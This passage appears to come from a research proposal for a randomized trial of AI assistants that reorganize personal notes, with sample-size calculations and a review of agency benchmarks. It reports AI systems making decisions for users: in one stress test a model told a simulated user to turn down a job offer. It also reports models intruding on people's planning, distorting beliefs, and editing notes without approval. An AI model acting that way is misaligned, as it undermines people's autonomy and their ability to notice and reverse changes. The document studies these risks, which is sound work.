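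**Diversity.** Every participant includes notes on one shared subject, such as work, and later answers the same question about it from memory. Random assignment puts about a quarter of those notes under each treatment. Researchers can then apply the diversity measures described earlier to the answers within each treatment. If 49 people per treatment finish, their answers form 1,176 pairs, but each person's answer appears in 48 of them, so this outcome is much less precise than it would be with 1,176 independent pairs.

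**Naming and reversing changes.** The person lists the changes they remember, then tries to find and undo three important ones. Asking whether they feel in control would be easier, but it wouldn't test whether they can do this. *JudgmentLens* (2026), which presents an AI tool for reading court judgments, acknowledges that its questionnaire measured perceived control and not whether users detected errors.

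This outcome also tests some designers' assumption that an agent doesn't need approval to edit a user's own notes. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for personal agents, requires approval for steps that are irreversible, affect other people or cost money, but exempts such edits. In practice, though, a person can reverse an edit only if they find out about it.

### How many people

In a paired comparison, each person contributes one number, their score under one treatment minus their score under another. The effect size d is the average of those differences divided by their standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about this many people:

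n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 7.84 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. So:

- d = 0.5: n ≈ 7.84 / 0.25 ≈ 32
- d = 0.2: n ≈ 7.84 / 0.04 = 196

If people's differences have a standard deviation of 16, an average difference of eight points has a d of 0.5, and the study needs about 32 people (the exact calculation for small samples adds a couple more). If the standard deviation is 40, the same eight points has a d of 0.2, and the study needs 196. If a fifth of participants drop out, researchers need to recruit 245 to finish with 196.

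Giving each person only one treatment would require far more people. If people's scores under the two treatments have a correlation of 0.5, a trial with separate groups needs about 126 people to match the statistical power of a trial in which 32 people each receive both treatments.

These numbers assume one main comparison, which the researchers should name in advance. No single choice suits everyone, but I would compare automatic reorganization with self-organizing, scored on unaided explanation, because that addresses the question most in dispute. Four treatments make six possible pairs, and testing all six with a suitably strict threshold would require about 303 people instead of 196.

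A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two treatments are equally good. With 196 people, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.14 standard deviations on either side of the result, so a result near zero is informative. With 30 people, it extends about 0.36, so the true effect could still be a useful benefit or a real loss.

### How many claims

Suppose the audit covers 300 claims and finds no distortions. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, and the claims are independent, the chance of seeing 300 clean ones is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance at 5% gives the upper bound:

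(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

An audit that finds no distortions in 300 claims is consistent with a distortion rate of up to about 1%, or 50 claims in a collection of 5,000. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of claims audited. It assumes that the author catches every distortion. If they caught only 70% of the planted distortions, the bound rises to about 1.4%.

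Claims from one person's notes are not independent, because they share a writing style, a few subjects and a single judge. An assistant that misreads one person's question marks may do so 20 times in that person's notes and never in the notes of someone who doesn't use them. *Split Body Trials in Systematic Reviews and Meta‐Analyses* (Livingstone, Dwan and Chaplin, 2025) calls ignoring this kind of dependence a unit-of-analysis error.

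Statisticians often correct for it by dividing the number of claims by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per person and ρ is how strongly errors cluster within a person, from 0 to 1. With ten people, 30 claims each and a ρ of 0.1:

300 / (1 + 29 × 0.1) = 300 / 3.9 ≈ 77

The audit then gives as much information as about 77 independent claims, and the upper bound is nearly 4%. Researchers can't estimate ρ from an audit with no errors, so they would have to take it from an earlier study or show several values. If all 300 claims came from one person, the audit would provide evidence about that person's notes but almost none about anyone else's.

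### Drift or a change of mind

People change their minds without help from an assistant. If someone blamed their runs for their poor sleep in March and blames coffee in June, the reorganized page may have misled them, or they may have slept well for two weeks after giving up coffee.

To separate the assistant's effect from ordinary change, each person could assign a probability to ten beliefs per set before the treatments and again a year later. Suppose the probability shifts by at least 20 percentage points for 12% of beliefs in the untouched sets and 20% in the automatic sets. The 12% estimates ordinary change, so the extra 8 percentage points are the assistant's share.

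Some of that extra change may be good, since the assistant might have put two contradictory notes side by side and prompted the person to think again. So researchers should also ask people for their reasons. Someone who answers "I slept badly on three nights without coffee" is citing evidence from outside the notes. If someone instead relies on the notes alone, answering "My notes say it was the coffee", and the assistant wrote that claim without support from the original notes, the change looks like harmful drift.

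People can invent reasons, as the choice-blindness experiments showed, so researchers need to both compare the results with the untouched sets and check the stated reasons against the original notes. A shift would be hard to explain as an ordinary change of mind if it were more common in the automatic sets, moved toward the assistant's wording and had no support in the original notes.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) count people as disempowered when their beliefs are inaccurate, or when their value judgments or actions don't fit their own values. Changing behavior or losing a skill doesn't qualify by itself, as when someone who has GPS forgets how to navigate by the stars. On that view, a person who no longer files their own notes has lost something important only if it affects what they believe or do.

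### Existing tests of user agency

Several research groups already test whether AI systems support their users' agency, but none of these tests could replace the trial.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measured six behaviors in 25 AI assistants: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, deferring important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. For each behavior, one model wrote 500 requests from imaginary users, and another scored the assistants' replies by deducting points for specific faults. Average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for avoiding value manipulation. The judging model agreed only moderately with the average of 468 human raters, but more closely than individual raters did.

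Asking clarifying questions matters a great deal for a note like "Late run?", and the newest models in the study did it far more often than older ones. Correcting misinformation is harder to apply to notes, because a correction that supports the user in a conversation falsifies the record when made inside an old diary entry. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a target, and note that agency also depends on longer interactions, which their test doesn't cover.

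*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) drew 809 measures from 26 benchmarks and tested ten models in 48,540 conversations of up to six turns, with Claude Sonnet 5 playing the user. On agency and purpose, the models showed the desired behavior 56% of the time and avoided the undesired behavior 44% of the time. On learning, the figures were 46% and 16%. In one conversation, a simulated user weighing a job offer grew impatient with balanced advice, and GPT-5.6 Terra told them to turn down the offer.

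These were stress tests, so the percentages don't show how often such things happen in ordinary use. On one benchmark, about AI intruding on people's planning, every model failed every test of avoiding harm. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say this result needs an audit before anyone attributes it to the models. They also say that passing an agency test does not show that users become more autonomous.

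Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations between real users and Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand showed severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality. The study mostly measured potential because a transcript rarely shows what a person did next. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with more potential for disempowerment had above-average approval ratings, which is another reason not to use satisfaction as the main outcome.

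All three studies examine conversations. An assistant that edits files overnight may have no conversation to examine, and its effect may appear only when someone rereads a page a year later. A trial on notes would measure that effect directly, but it should also log every edit, with the prompt and the model's version, so that researchers can examine what the assistant did. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a randomized trial of an AI agent for personal reflection that measured outcomes without examining the conversations. The results had several possible explanations, and researchers had to go back and code the conversations to choose between them.

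### Privacy, time and new models

Participants in this trial would audit their own notes, so they wouldn't have to show researchers ten years of diaries, which few people would agree to do. Software on each person's computer could run the tests and send researchers only scores and counts. The notes would still reach the assistant's provider unless the model runs locally, and they mention people such as Ana who never agreed to take part. Researchers couldn't check participants' verdicts without reading the notes, so they might ask to see a small sample. People who refuse to join may have the most private notes, and the results might not apply to them.

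A year of follow-up is worthwhile because notes become harder to judge as their author forgets the context. The 12-month test should cover different topics from the four-week test, because someone who has already explained the coffee theory will remember it better. More people will also have dropped out by then, and if those who disliked the assistant leave first, the remaining results will make it look more helpful than it is.

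Labs release new models every few months, and a provider may change or retire the one in the trial. Researchers can stay with one version throughout, or use a model they can download and keep. If they have to switch, they should move all participants to the new model between complete rounds of the four treatments, so that each person's comparisons within a round involve only one model. Either way, the results will apply to an assistant that many people no longer use.

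Researchers can quickly update the audit for a new model by running the model on the saved original notes and asking the people who wrote them to check another sample of claims. Updating the learning results would require new notes or new people, because the participants have already organized, discussed and been tested on the original notes.
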